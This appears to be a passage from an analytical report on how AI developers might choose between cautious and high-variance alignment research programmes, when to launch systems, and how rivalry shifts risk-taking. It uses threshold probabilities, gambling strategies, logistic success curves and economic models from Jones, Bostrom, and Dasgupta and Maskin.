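The steady and long-shot programmes from the start of the report (both with mean quality 50, and with standard deviations of 5 and 20 respectively) show when caution helps. The *success threshold*, T, is the minimum quality that counts as success. A result's value depends only on whether it reaches T, not on how far above or below T it is.

To find the chance of success, measure the distance from the mean to the threshold in standard deviations. For a bell curve, the chance of a result above T is

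P(success) = Φ((mean − T)/standard deviation)

where Φ(z) is the probability that a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a value below z. With T at 40, steady's mean is two standard deviations above the threshold, and Φ(2) is 97.7 percent. Long shot's mean is only half a standard deviation above it, and Φ(0.5) is 69.1 percent.

| Success threshold | Steady | Long shot |
|---|---|---|
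| 40 | 97.7% | 69.1% |
| 50 | 50% | 50% |
| 60 | 2.3% | 30.9% |
| 70 | 0.003% | 15.9% |

A wider spread of outcomes lowers the chance of success if the mean is above the threshold and raises it if the mean is below. All-or-nothing outcomes therefore favour caution when the developer expects to clear the threshold and long shots when it does not. Two developers could agree on how good success would be and how bad failure would be, and still choose opposite programmes because they disagree about how hard alignment is.

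A long shot can be worth choosing even if its average result is worse. If long shot's mean falls to 45, the two programmes are equally good when

(50 − T)/5 = (45 − T)/20

which gives T ≈ 51.7. Above that threshold, the developer should give up five points of average quality for the wider spread. With T at 60, long shot would still succeed 22.7 percent of the time, about ten times as often as steady.

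### Bold play

Mathematicians have studied a similar problem in gambling. *Improving on bold play when the gambler is restricted* (Schweinsberg, 2018) describes a gambler who needs to reach a certain sum and makes even-money bets until he has it or is broke. Lester Dubins and Leonard Savage proved that if he has less than an even chance of winning each bet, his best strategy is *bold play*, which means staking everything he has, or just enough to reach the goal if that is less. Sheldon Ross showed that if the odds favour him and he bets whole dollars, he should use *timid play*, which means staking one dollar at a time.

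Take a gambler who has $100, needs $200 and wins each bet with probability p. Bold play settles the matter in one bet, so his chance is p. With timid play his chance is

1/(1 + ((1 − p)/p)^100)

If p is 0.4, bold play succeeds 40 percent of the time, while timid play succeeds fewer than three times in a billion billion. Timid play does so badly because each one-dollar bet loses 20 cents on average, and over hundreds of bets luck almost never makes up for the losses. If p is 0.6, timid play is almost certain to succeed, while bold play succeeds only 60 percent of the time.

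For a developer, timid play resembles making a long series of small improvements to a method that already works fairly well, and bold play resembles putting everything into one untested design. If the small improvements are making its systems safer overall, the developer should continue with them. If the systems are becoming more dangerous faster than the improvements make them safer, continuing will only make failure more certain.

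A gambler who is short of time may have to take risks even when the odds are good. Ekhad and Zeilberger (2011), in *How to Gamble If You're in a Hurry*, calculate that timid play at p = 0.6 takes an average of 500 bets to finish. Staking about a tenth of the gambler's money each time is a compromise that takes about 45 bets and still succeeds 99.99 percent of the time, but even 45 bets may be too many for a gambler with a fixed deadline.

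To find the best stake under a deadline, they work backwards from the last bet. If f(i, t) is the best chance of success with i dollars and t bets left, then

f(i, t) = the largest value, over all stakes x, of (1 − p) × f(i − x, t − 1) + p × f(i + x, t − 1)

With p = 0.6 and only one or two bets left, the gambler with $100 should stake all of it, which gives him a 60 percent chance of success. With three bets left, he should stake $50 first. He then succeeds if he wins at least two of the three bets, and his chance rises to 64.8 percent. With more bets left, he could stake less on each and come closer to certain success.

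Frederick Smith, the founder of FedEx, reportedly faced a deadline of this kind when the company had $5,000 left and could not pay a $24,000 fuel bill. He took the money to Las Vegas and won $27,000 at blackjack. Casino odds are against the player, but keeping the $5,000 would not have paid the bill.

Bold play can also be a mistake. A gambler who has $49, needs $100 and may stake at most $30 at a time does better to stake $29 than $30 when his chance of winning each bet is small enough. If he loses $30, he has $19, and three wins in a row bring him to $38, $68 and then $98. If he loses $29, he has $20, and three wins bring him to $40, $70 and then $100. Schweinsberg proves that for some limits on stakes, bold play is never the best strategy at unfavourable odds, however close to even they are. A developer with poor odds might likewise do well to hold back a little money or staff, if that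 leaves it able to recover from one failure.

### The logistic success curve

The threshold formula suggests when to take risks, and a related idea concerns how much good a given amount of safety work does. *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve* (Yudkowsky, 2017) tells the story of a company that wants to build drones that buy and sell goods in poor countries. Its founder, Mr. Topaz, has no interest in security. An investor asks a security expert to advise Topaz, arguing that raising the chance of secure drones from 0 to 10 percent would be very valuable.

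The expert replies that effort multiplies the odds of success rather than adding percentage points. She puts the odds against Mr. Topaz at 1,000,000 to 1. Tactful advice might make him five times as likely to succeed, but at 200,000 to 1 his chance would still round to zero. If the project had started with a 15 percent chance, it would make sense to look for ways to raise that to 30 or even 80 percent.

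In the language of log-odds, each piece of work adds a certain amount to x, the log-odds of success, and the probability follows an S-shaped curve called the logistic curve:

p = 1/(1 + e^−x)

Adding one unit to x multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.7. How much this raises the probability depends heavily on the starting point on the curve.

| Chance of success before | Chance after one more unit of log-odds | Gain in percentage points |
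|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.7% | 1.7 |
| 5% | 12.5% | 7.5 |
| 50% | 73% | 23 |
| 90% | 96% | 6 |
| 99% | 99.6% | 0.6 |

The success threshold gives one reason to expect such a curve. If the quality of research is spread according to a logistic distribution, which looks like a bell curve with somewhat fatter tails, then

log-odds of success = (mean − T)/s

where s measures the spread. Raising the mean by s always adds one unit of log-odds, wherever the threshold is. Two people can therefore agree on how much a project improves alignment research and still disagree about whether it is worth funding. The same project might cut the risk of failure from 20 to 10 percent in an optimist's view and raise the chance of success from 1 to about 2.2 percent in a pessimist's.

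The formula also applies to the choice of programme. Making the spread four times as wide divides the log-odds by four, which lowers a 98 percent chance of success to 73 percent and raises a 1.8 percent chance to 27 percent.

### Where safety work pays most

The slope of the curve gives the value of a small amount of extra work. Since 1 − p equals e^−x/(1 + e^−x), the slope is

dp/dx = e^−x/(1 + e^−x)² = p(1 − p)

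The rate at which the probability of success, p, rises with its log-odds is p(1 − p). This rate is largest at p = 50 percent, where it equals 0.25. It is 0.09 at 10 or 90 percent and about 0.01 at 1 or 99 percent. A tenth of a unit of log-odds therefore adds about 2.5 percentage points to an even chance but only about 0.1 points to a chance of 1 percent. If several problems are equally important and progress on them is equally easy, a lone developer should work on those where success and failure are about equally likely.

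When the odds are poor, a long effort gains more per step than a small one, because each step brings the project closer to the steep part of the curve. Starting from a 1 percent chance, the first unit of log-odds adds 1.7 percentage points, the second adds 4.3 and the third adds 10. Someone facing poor odds may therefore have good reason to do a great deal of work or none, but little reason to do a small amount and stop.

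These results assume that every unit of log-odds takes the same amount of work, but early work on a problem may be much more productive than later work. Suppose the odds of success are proportional to the number of researchers. If ten researchers give a 10 percent chance, a hundred would give about 53 percent. The eleventh researcher would add about 0.9 percentage points and the hundred-and-first only about 0.25, even though the hundred-and-first joins when the chance is close to 50 percent. So a low chance of success is a poor reason to avoid a problem that hardly anyone has worked on.

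Uncertainty about the problem's difficulty also affects which work a developer should choose. If a developer thinks its chance of success is equally likely to be 1 percent or 50 percent, almost all the value of extra work comes from the second possibility, because the same work raises the chance of success 25 times as much there. The developer should give more weight to work that would help in that case, but this doesn't require believing that the problem is easy. In Yudkowsky's story, the investor offers to assume that everything the expert says is false, since otherwise she has little hope of winning. The expert answers that somebody might do this once in a lifetime, but people who do it repeatedly soon end up planning for an imaginary world. Five independent assumptions, each with a 20 percent chance of being true, have only about a 3 in 10,000 chance of all being true.

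### Long shots under pessimism

The shape of the logistic curve gives pessimists another reason to prefer uncertain programmes. Below 50 percent, the curve gets steeper as it rises, so doubling a gain in log-odds more than doubles the increase in the chance of success. Suppose one programme is certain to add one unit of log-odds, and another has an even chance of adding two units or nothing. Starting from 5 percent, the first programme raises the chance of success to 12.5 percent. The second leaves it at 5 percent or raises it to 28 percent, for an average of 16.5 percent. Starting from 50 percent, the certain programme does better, raising the chance to 73 percent compared with an average of 69 percent for the gamble.

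*Don't die with dignity; instead play to your outs* (Ladish, 2022) recommends a way of thinking from the card game Magic: The Gathering to people who believe humanity is very likely to fail at alignment. A player who is far behind should work out which cards could still win him the game, called his *outs*, and play as though he will draw one, even if that is unlikely. Trying to limit his losses instead usually just means losing more slowly.

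Ladish says people who know of no outs should look for some, for example by searching for new alignment methods, finding talented researchers or gaining time through better governance. He does not recommend betting everything on one clever scheme. A plan may need several unlikely things to go right, and he thinks it reasonable to work on one of them without expecting all the others to succeed.

Several readers objected that a card player knows what is in his deck, but nobody knows all the ways humanity might survive, so a person who sees only one way to win may ruin other ways without noticing. One reader added that inventing a plan that does enormous damage is much easier than inventing one that solves the problem, so even a few people with bad plans could outweigh many with good ones. Ladish agreed that this was a legitimate worry, but thought it was a bigger problem that too few people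 were trying to make good plans. He had recently spoken to a leading alignment researcher whose motivation had suffered from hearing that every plan would fail.

### When failure does harm

The threshold formula treats all failures alike, so it can't tell a harmless failed experiment from one that prevents anybody else from succeeding. To include that difference, let b be the chance of a good outcome without the plan, s the chance that the plan itself succeeds, and h the chance that a failed plan destroys every other way to succeed. With the plan, the chance of a good outcome is

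s + (1 − s)(1 − h)b

This is greater than b when

s/(1 − s) > h × b/(1 − b)

The chance that the plan succeeds must be greater than the chance of success without it multiplied by the chance that its failure ruins everything else.

If failure does no harm, h is zero and any plan with some chance of success is worth trying, setting aside the resources it takes. If failure always destroys every other chance of a good outcome, the plan must be more likely to succeed than all the alternatives together. Pessimists estimate a lower b, which makes dangerous plans look better to them. Someone who puts the chance of a good outcome without the plan at 1 percent would accept a plan with a 3 percent chance of success, even if its failure destroyed all other hope. If the true chance without the plan was 20 percent, going ahead would cut the chance of a good outcome from 20 to 3 percent.

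This objection to long shots is stronger for deployment than for research. A developer can test an unusual alignment idea on a small model and drop it if it fails, without harming other ideas. If the idea fails after the developer releases a powerful system that depends on it, there may be no second chance. Worley's caution therefore fits decisions about what to release better than decisions about what to study, as long as researchers can tell when an idea has failed. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* describes undetected errors that would remove much of this difference, because a failed idea could pass from research into a released system without anyone noticing.

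### When the odds are wrong

The choice between steady and long shot depends on whether the mean is above the threshold, and nobody knows where the threshold for AI alignment is. If a developer's best guess is 60 but it could easily be wrong, with a standard deviation of 15, its uncertainty about the threshold adds to the spread of each programme:

P(success) = Φ((mean − best guess of T)/√(programme variance + threshold variance))

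The steady approach's chance of success rises from 2.3 to 26 percent and the long shot's from 31 to 34 percent, so the long shot's lead shrinks from 29 points to 8. If the best guess of the problem's difficulty is 40, the steady approach leads by a similar amount, at 74 percent against 66. A developer that is very unsure how hard the problem is therefore has less to gain from choosing the right amount of variance. Even a small chance of serious harm might then rule out the long shot.

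Developers may also misjudge the programmes themselves. Worley discusses the *optimizer's curse*: when someone chooses the option with the highest estimated value, its real value tends to be lower than the estimate, even if the separate estimates are unbiased, because the option that looks best has probably been overestimated by chance. For example, if ten programmes all have a true mean of 50 and the errors in the estimates have a standard deviation of 10, the best-looking one will appear to have a mean of about 65.

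With a threshold of 60, this mistake could make a developer too cautious. Believing that its mean was 65, it would choose the steady version of the programme, expecting an 84 percent chance of success. Its real chance would be 2.3 percent, compared with 31 percent for the riskier version. Too much pessimism about a good programme would lead a developer to take too much risk. These errors are probably largest for new ideas with no track record, so a developer should run cheap tests before deciding how much risk it needs to take.

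### Funding several programmes

A developer rarely has to put everything into one programme. If it funds several independent long shots and needs only one to work, its chance of success is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

where p is each programme's chance and n is the number of programmes. With the threshold at 60, one long shot succeeds 31 percent of the time, but at least one of three succeeds 67 percent of the time. Dividing a fixed budget three ways would probably make each programme worse. Even so, if the mean quality of each fell from 50 to 45, the chance that at least one would succeed would still be 54 percent. Splitting the budget beats one fully funded long shot as long as each programme's mean stays above about 36.

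A mixture of steady work and long shots can protect a developer that doesn't know the threshold. Suppose that T is equally likely to be 40 or 60. One steady programme and one long shot then have the same overall chance of success, 50 percent. If the developer can afford two programmes and needs one success, its choices look like this:

| Programmes funded | Threshold 40 | Threshold 60 | Average |
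|---|---|---|---|
| Two independent steady | 99.9% | 4.5% | 52% |
| One steady, one long shot | 99.3% | 32% | 66% |
| Two independent long shots | 90% | 52% | 71% |
| Two long shots that succeed or fail together | 69% | 31% | 50% |

Two independent long shots do best here because the developer can discard the worse result. But research programmes at one company often share data, staff and assumptions. If two long shots depend on the same mistaken idea, they will fail together, and the mixture is better. A long shot adds most to a portfolio when it could work even if the developer's main approach is wrong.

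The calculation also assumes that the developer can recognise a success and that failures do no harm. If it launched three systems based on different long shots and any one failure would be catastrophic, all three would have to work. With the threshold at 60, the chance that they all work is 0.31³, or about 3 percent. Trying more approaches in the laboratory raises the chance of finding one that works, but each additional system launched adds to the risk of catastrophe.

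## How fast to go without a rival

A developer that has found a promising research programme still has to decide when to launch the resulting system. With no rivals, it can wait without being overtaken. But while it waits, customers go without the benefits, some people who would have gained from the system die, and an unrelated disaster may strike. However, safety work during the delay can make success more likely.

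### The waiting rule

Suppose a successful launch is worth a fixed amount G, a failed launch is worth nothing, and each year of delay takes away a fraction r of the value of success. If p(t) is the chance of success at time t, the expected value of launching then is

V(t) = e^−rt × p(t) × G

The developer should wait as long as V is rising. Its slope is

V′(t) = e^−rt × G × (p′(t) − r × p(t))

where p′(t) is the rate at which the chance of success is rising. The slope is positive when

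p′(t)/p(t) > r

The developer should therefore wait as long as another year of delay raises the chance of success proportionally more than it reduces the value of the prize. This condition doesn't depend on G, so a larger prize is no reason to launch earlier or later.

If each year of delay reduces the value of success, G, by 2 percent, a developer that can raise its chance of success from 80 to 84 percent in a year should wait, because that proportional rise of 5 percent exceeds the loss. Launching now is worth 0.80 × G, and launching next year is worth 0.98 × 0.84 × G, or about 0.82 × G. If another year would raise the chance only from 97 to 98 percent, the developer should launch now, because the proportional rise is about 1 percent. Removing all the remaining risk would justify a delay of about eleven years at 80 percent, but only about a year and a half at 97 percent.

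If safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year, the developer should launch once the risk falls to about 17 percent. Another year of work would cut the risk to 15.3 percent and raise the chance of success from 83 to 84.7 percent, a relative gain of about 2 percent, which would only offset the 2 percent of the prize's value lost to delay. If each year of delay reduced that value by 1 percent instead, the developer should wait until the risk was about 9 percent. These risks are high because the model assumes that a developer whose launch fails loses only the prize. If failure also destroyed things the developer already had, it should wait longer.

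A developer that looks only one year ahead may launch too early. Suppose the chance of success will rise from 80 to 81 percent in the first year and to 90 percent in the second. Launching at once is worth 0.80 × G, and launching after one year is worth slightly less, 0.98 × 0.81 × G, or about 0.79 × G. But launching after two years is worth 0.98² × 0.90 × G, or about 0.86 × G. The developer therefore needs to forecast how safety research will progress.

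### When further gains are worth less

The waiting rule treats success as a single prize, but the gains from AI can be small or large, and people who are already rich may value further gains less. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, studies how this affects the risk that a society should take. His society can use an AI that makes consumption grow by 10 percent a year but has a 1 percent chance of killing everyone for each year of use. To keep the model simple, he assumes that all the growth and danger arrive at once, and that survivors then consume the same amount for ever. The society chooses T, the number of years of use, to maximise

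expected utility = e^−δT × u(c₀ × e^gT)

- g is the growth rate and δ is the yearly hazard.
- c₀ is consumption per person today.
- u(c) is the utility of consuming c, on a scale where death is zero.

More use is worthwhile as long as

u(c)/(c × u′(c)) < g/δ

The left side is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts the value of a year of life in the United States at about $250,000 and annual consumption per person at about $40,000, which gives a ratio of about 6. The right side is 10 percent divided by 1 percent, or 10. The society should therefore start using the AI and stop when people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

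With logarithmic utility, where every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of utility, the society should use the AI until consumption has risen 55-fold. This takes 40 years and carries a 33 percent total risk of extinction. The coefficient of relative risk aversion, γ, measures how quickly the utility of extra consumption diminishes, and it is 1 in the logarithmic case. At γ = 2, the society should use the AI for only 4.5 years and accept a 4 percent risk. At γ = 3, it should stop after 2.4 years, with a 2 percent risk.

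The drop is so steep because utility has a ceiling when γ is above 1. At γ = 2, utility is 7 − 1/c, where c is consumption relative to today's. People today already have 6 of a possible 7 units, so they would lose 6 units from extinction but gain only 1 from unlimited wealth.

The results also depend heavily on the hazard, and Jones says that he made up the values he uses. If the hazard is 2 percent a year instead of 1, g/δ is only 5, and the society should never use the AI, even with logarithmic utility.

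In a second model, Jones considers a single decision to adopt an AI with a one-time risk of extinction. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year, so life expectancy is 100 years. The table gives the highest risk worth taking for three possible benefits.

| γ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption at once | 10% growth and lifespans doubled to 200 years |
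|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (nearly logarithmic) | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

At γ = 2 or 3, even infinite wealth justifies only a small risk, while longer lives justify a risk of more than one in four. This is because extra years of life do not lose value as people get richer, and because developing the AI would trade one risk of death for another. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) also finds very little tolerance of extinction risk when risk aversion is above 1, however much AI speeds up growth.

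Caring more about the future can raise or lower the acceptable risk. With γ = 2 and infinite consumption, discounting the future much less lowers the acceptable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 percent if lifespans stay the same, because extinction would destroy a more valuable future. If lifespans double, the acceptable risk rises from 30 to 91 percent, because all future generations would also live longer. The 91 percent figure assumes a constant birth rate, which makes the population grow faster when fewer people die. In another example, Jones fixes the number of births and the length of each life and does not discount the future at all. Doubling lifespans then justifies a risk of up to 50 percent.

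Jones points out that he treats a 10 percent chance of extinction as equal to the certain death of 10 percent of the population. Many people think extinction is worse and would accept less risk. He also leaves out the option of delaying while safety improves. Tom Houlden added this option in an essay also called *‘The AI Dilemma’*. In August 2025, Houlden reported that an error in his code had affected the results on pauses, and that after he corrected it, a pause was worthwhile in some cases.

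### Bostrom's two answers

In terms of the waiting rule, Bostrom put safety ahead of speed in *Astronomical Waste* because r is very small for someone who counts everyone who might ever live. A year is a tiny part of a future that could last billions of years. If each year of delay reduced the future's value by a millionth, raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent would justify waiting about 12,000 years.

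Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, asks what would be best for people who are alive now. He calls this a person-affecting perspective and does not claim that it is the right one overall. These people have an average of about 40 years left, and roughly 170,000 of them die every day. Superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, might end ageing. If everyone then had the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once would lengthen the average life if

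(1 − risk) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any risk below about 97 percent. If life expectancy rose only to 60 years, the limit would be 33 percent. Bostrom compares the choice to risky surgery for a disease that will otherwise kill the patient.

This comparison allows only an immediate launch or none at all. Bostrom next lets safety work reduce the risk by a fixed proportion each year while people continue to die at today's rate. These are some of the delays that maximise average life expectancy:

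| Yearly cut in risk | Risk now 5% | Risk now 20% | Risk now 50% | Risk now 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now |
| 1% | Launch now | Launch now | Launch now | 14 years |
| 10% | Launch now | 8 months | 9.4 years | 13.8 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.6 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 1.9 years |

The model is close to the waiting rule with r at 2.5 percent, since about one person in forty dies each year. In the 10 percent row, it is always best to launch when the risk has fallen to about 19 percent, or immediately if it is already lower. Delays are short when safety work is very fast, because it is soon done. They are also short when safety work is very slow and the risk is not extreme, because too many people would die before the work made much difference.

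If future years are discounted at 3 percent a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 years today and one of 40 years about 18, so the highest acceptable risk for an immediate launch falls from 97 to 44 percent. That limit rises to about 72 percent if life after superintelligence is twice as good as life now. Bostrom also considers people who value each additional year of life less than the one before. This typically lengthens the best delay, but the effect is much smaller than the effect of Jones's γ on the acceptable risk.

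### A quick approach and a brief pause

Bostrom expects safety research to speed up when researchers can study a system that is ready to launch, and to slow down again once they have solved the easier problems. In one of his scenarios, AGI is five years away and safety work reduces the risk by 5 percent a year until then. After AGI arrives, the risk falls at a rate of 70 percent a year for about four months, 25 percent a year for the next year and 5 percent a year for the five years after that. In this scenario, the best pause once AGI is available is about nine months if the risk today is 20 percent, and 1.3 years if it is 50 percent.

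If people could also choose when AGI arrives, their best option in this scenario would be to skip the five-year approach. With a risk of 20 percent today, they would build AGI at once, pause for 1.3 years and launch it 3.7 years before it would otherwise have become available. Bostrom calls this strategy "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The argument for it depends on the burst of progress at the end, for which Bostrom offers plausible reasons but no measurements. There is less to gain from rushing to the pause if most useful safety research can be done on weaker systems, or if it takes many years no matter which systems researchers can study.

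Running safety tests during the pause can work better than setting a launch date in advance. Bostrom models a developer that doesn't know how dangerous its system is and tests it repeatedly as safety work progresses. The best plan in this model is to launch early if the system keeps passing and to keep working if it keeps failing. This shortens the average wait in some scenarios and lengthens it in others. The tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on the results.

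Bostrom warns that a badly designed pause could be worse than none. Pausing too early may use up people's willingness to pause later. Chips and algorithms might keep improving during the pause, so that AI advances suddenly when the pause ends. A temporary pause could also become permanent. Pauses that competing developers have to agree on raise further problems.

### What would reverse the answer

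Bostrom's two papers give different advice mainly because one counts only living people and the other also counts future generations. Living people would lose at most the rest of their lives to extinction, and many of them will die soon anyway. If future generations count too, extinction would also take away everything they would have had, while a few decades of delay would take away very little.

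Even modest concern for later generations can greatly lengthen the delay people would choose. One reader of the 2026 paper recalculated the delays for people willing to give up 10 percent of their own life expectancy for later generations. If the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year, they would wait 11 years instead of 8 months. Their life expectancy would fall from 1,120 to 1,008 years, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19 to about 6 percent. The case for an early launch is therefore fragile, since people with a thousand years to gain can make the future much safer by giving up a small share of that time.

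Several readers objected that living people care about what happens after they die, since they want their children to have good lives and do not want humanity to end. Bostrom replied that people also care about their parents, who would benefit from an earlier launch, and that he was working out one part of a more complete moral view. The point about parents is a reasonable reply to the concern for family, but it does not address the wish for humanity to continue. Bostrom agreed that this wish belongs in a separate analysis of existential risk, which he has not yet written.

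Other objections concern the values of success and failure. Readers pointed out that failure could be worse than death, for instance if whoever controlled the AI kept everyone else in servitude. The model cannot include such outcomes because it gives failure a value of zero. Another reader asked why everybody should expect a longer life when the treatments might go only to the rich. If only a tenth of people reached 1,400 years and the rest stayed at 40, average life expectancy would still be 176 years. An immediate launch would then raise the average at any risk below about 77 percent, but nine people in ten would take that risk and gain nothing.

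If medicine could slow ageing without superintelligence, fewer people would die during a delay, so waiting would do less harm. In one of Bostrom's scenarios, with AGI already available and a starting risk of 50 percent, a collapse in the death rate lengthens the best pause from 1.3 to 6.3 years. Some readers thought he should have given such breakthroughs their own probability in the main model, and he agreed that progress in longevity medicine would be a good way to make longer delays worthwhile.

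### Why standing still can be dangerous

Waiting seems to have little downside for someone who cares about the long-term future, but only if the world is safe in the meantime. *Existential Risk and Growth* (Trammell and Aschenbrenner, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of danger from technology. *State risk* comes from having a technology. For example, once many people can engineer pathogens, the danger continues even if nobody invents anything new. *Transition risk* comes from developing a technology, for example when someone runs an experiment whose results nobody can predict.

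With state risk, the danger at each level of technology is the hazard at that level multiplied by the time spent there. Suppose the world has to pass through a stage with a hazard of 0.5 percent a year before it develops technology that makes it safe. If that takes 40 years, the chance of catastrophe is about 18 percent. At twice the speed, the chance is about 10 percent. If progress stops at the dangerous stage, the chance reaches about 99 percent after 900 years and keeps rising towards certainty. Even going back to an earlier, safer stage would not help for long. Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that a world returned to 1924 would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

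Speed helps here only if the hazard eventually falls towards zero. Otherwise, a catastrophe will happen sooner or later at any speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's reason to hope that the hazard will fall is similar to Jones's result. As people get richer, they value extra consumption less and survival more, so they should be willing to give up more consumption for safety. The hazard might therefore rise at first and fall later.

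The effect of speed on transition risk depends on how the hazard responds to it. Suppose the hazard at each moment is proportional to speed raised to the power ζ. Going faster also means spending less time on each step, so the danger per step is proportional to

speed^(ζ − 1)

If ζ is 1, going faster doesn't change the total risk, because the greater danger per year exactly offsets the shorter time. Jones's model implicitly assumes this, since its total risk depends on how far the society goes and not on how quickly. If ζ is 2, doubling the speed doubles the danger of each step, and if ζ is 0.5, doubling the speed reduces that danger by 29 percent. If transition risk is the only risk, stopping altogether is always safest.

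When both kinds of risk are present, the safest speed may be somewhere in between. Let the yearly hazard be 0.1 percent from existing technology plus 0.4 percent × speed² from new technology, where normal speed is 1. For a stretch of progress that takes 40 years at normal speed, the hazard adds up to

(40/speed) × (0.1% + 0.4% × speed²)

This comes to 20 percent at full speed and 16 percent at half speed. At quarter speed it rises back to 20 percent because the world spends 160 years exposed to existing dangers. In a newer version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the growth rate with the lowest total risk is typically above zero and may easily be high.

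State risk also changes the advice in *Astronomical Waste*. If the world has a 0.1 percent chance of destroying itself each year while it waits for safe superintelligence, and superintelligence would end that danger, each year of delay loses at least 0.1 percent of the future's expected value. Raising the chance of success from 80 to 81 percent then justifies waiting about 12 years, not 12,000. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) describes a related argument for speed. If safe superintelligence comes first, it could help humanity through the dangers of synthetic biology and other new technologies, which humanity would otherwise face alone.

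None of this shows that developers should hurry AI in particular. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's result for state risk is about speeding up all technologies together, including those that make the world safer. In one of their examples, a dangerous technology speeds up while safety measures improve on a fixed timetable. The faster path makes a catastrophe certain, while the slower one leaves a chance of survival. AI may resemble this example if safety research needs years of human work that more computing power cannot shorten. A lone developer could then reduce total risk by slowing its most dangerous work while continuing safety research at full speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner's optimistic results about policy also assume that governments respond well to danger, and they accept that a severe and lasting policy failure could make slower progress safer.

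## How rivalry changes the choice of research programme

A developer with rivals has to consider both how good its results will be and how they will compare with its rivals' results. Under a winner-take-all rule, the best result earns the whole prize and the others earn nothing. Even if the quality of a developer's system follows a single bell curve, its payoff then has two peaks, at zero and at the full prize. The developer should choose the programme most likely to come first, even if another would produce better systems on average.

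### A rival's score as the threshold

To win, a developer has to beat its rival's score, which takes the place of the success threshold in the earlier formula. Nobody knows that score in advance, so its variance counts too. If the two scores are independent and follow bell curves, the chance that A beats B is

P(A wins) = Φ((mean of A − mean of B)/√(variance of A + variance of B))

Suppose the leader's score has a mean of 60 and the laggard's has a mean of 50. Each can choose the steady programme or the long shot, with standard deviations of 5 and 20 as before. If both choose the steady programme, the laggard wins about 8 percent of the time. If only the laggard switches to the long shot, it wins 31 percent of the time. The table gives the leader's chance of winning.

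| Leader's programme | Laggard chooses steady | Laggard chooses long shot |
|---|---|---|
| Steady | 92% | 69% |
| Long shot | 69% | 64% |

The leader does better with the steady programme and the laggard with the long shot, whatever the other chooses. Variance helps the laggard so much that, against a leader running the steady programme, it would still prefer the long shot to the steady programme if the long shot's mean were 19 points lower, at 31.

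If two developers have the same mean score, neither gains from choosing a programme with more variance. Each wins half the time either way, because a wider spread adds as many losses as wins. With more than two developers, variance can help, because each has to beat the best of the others, and the best of several scores is usually above the mean.

| Number of equal developers | Chance of winning if all are steady | Chance for one that switches to the long shot | Average best score if all are steady | Average best score if all choose long shots |
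|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 53 | 61 |
| 3 | 33% | 45% | 54 | 67 |
| 10 | 10% | 36% | 58 | 81 |

In a field of ten, every developer has a reason to switch from the steady programme to the gamble. Once all ten have switched, each again has a 10 percent chance of building the best system, so none has gained on the others. But a developer that returned to the steady programme alone would have less than a 1 percent chance. The best system is much better than if all ten had stayed with the steady programme, so the gambling would benefit a world that could use the best result and discard the rest.

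### When a failed long shot does harm

The example can also include a disaster that happens whenever a system scores below 20 and the developer doesn't notice the low score before release. The long shot scores below 20 in 6.7 percent of cases, while the steady programme does so in about one case in a billion.

The laggard has little reason to worry about such scores, since it would have lost with them anyway. If winning is worth 100 to it, the long shot raises its expected prize from about 8 to 31. It would choose the long shot unless it would lose more than about 350 in a disaster. A company cannot lose more than it owns, so its losses may never reach that level. Curello, Sinander and Whitmeyer (2025) prove in *Outside options and risk attitude* that access to a fallback always makes a decision-maker less risk-averse, and they give bankruptcy as one example.

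For the world, the laggard's long shot raises the expected score of the better of the two systems from 60.3 to 64.2. This gain of about 4 points outweighs a 6.7 percent chance of disaster only if a disaster lowers the score by less than about 59 points. Losing the leader's system would alone lower it by about 60. The laggard's best choice therefore does the world much more harm than good if the disaster is at all serious. If ten developers all choose long shots, the chance of at least one disaster is about 50 percent.

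### Do races produce too much risk?

Economists have mostly studied research whose failure costs only the money spent on it. Even for this kind of research, they disagree about whether competition leads to too much risk or too little.

Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, compare two competing firms with a planner who chooses for society as a whole. The firms' results are x₁ and x₂. Society uses only the better one, so its benefit is the larger of the two numbers. The winner receives the full value of its own result, and the loser receives nothing. The value to society can be rewritten as

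max{x₁, x₂} = x₂ + max{x₁ − x₂, 0}

When Firm 1 wins, it receives x₁ but adds only x₁ − x₂ to society's benefit, because society would otherwise have had x₂. The remaining x₂ is value it takes from its rival, so it has too strong an incentive to do anything that increases this transfer.

In their example, each firm's result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 4 and 5. Firm 1 can switch to a project whose result is equally likely to fall anywhere between 3 and 6, which has the same mean. Working out the expected payoffs gives:

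| | Both firms narrow | Firm 1 wide | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firm 1's expected prize | 2.33 | 2.61 | +0.28 |
| Firm 2's expected prize | 2.33 | 2.28 | −0.06 |
| Expected benefit to society | 4.67 | 4.89 | +0.22 |

If the wide project cost 0.25 more than the narrow one, firm 1 would choose it even though society would gain only 0.22. Although firm 1 is equal to its rival, it gains here because the prize grows with the quality of the winning result. With a fixed prize, as in the leader-and-laggard example, it would gain nothing.

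Dasgupta and Maskin prove that firms take too much risk whenever

1 + (x/f) × f′(x) > 0

where f(x) is the probability density of a result x and f′(x) is its slope. This means that very good results must not become rare too quickly. Bell curves break the condition in their upper tail. It is a sufficient condition, however, not a necessary one, and two equal firms with bell-curve results still have too strong an incentive to gamble. If one of two steady developers with a mean of 50 switches to the long shot, its expected prize rises by 6.3 points, while society gains 5.4 and its rival loses 0.9.

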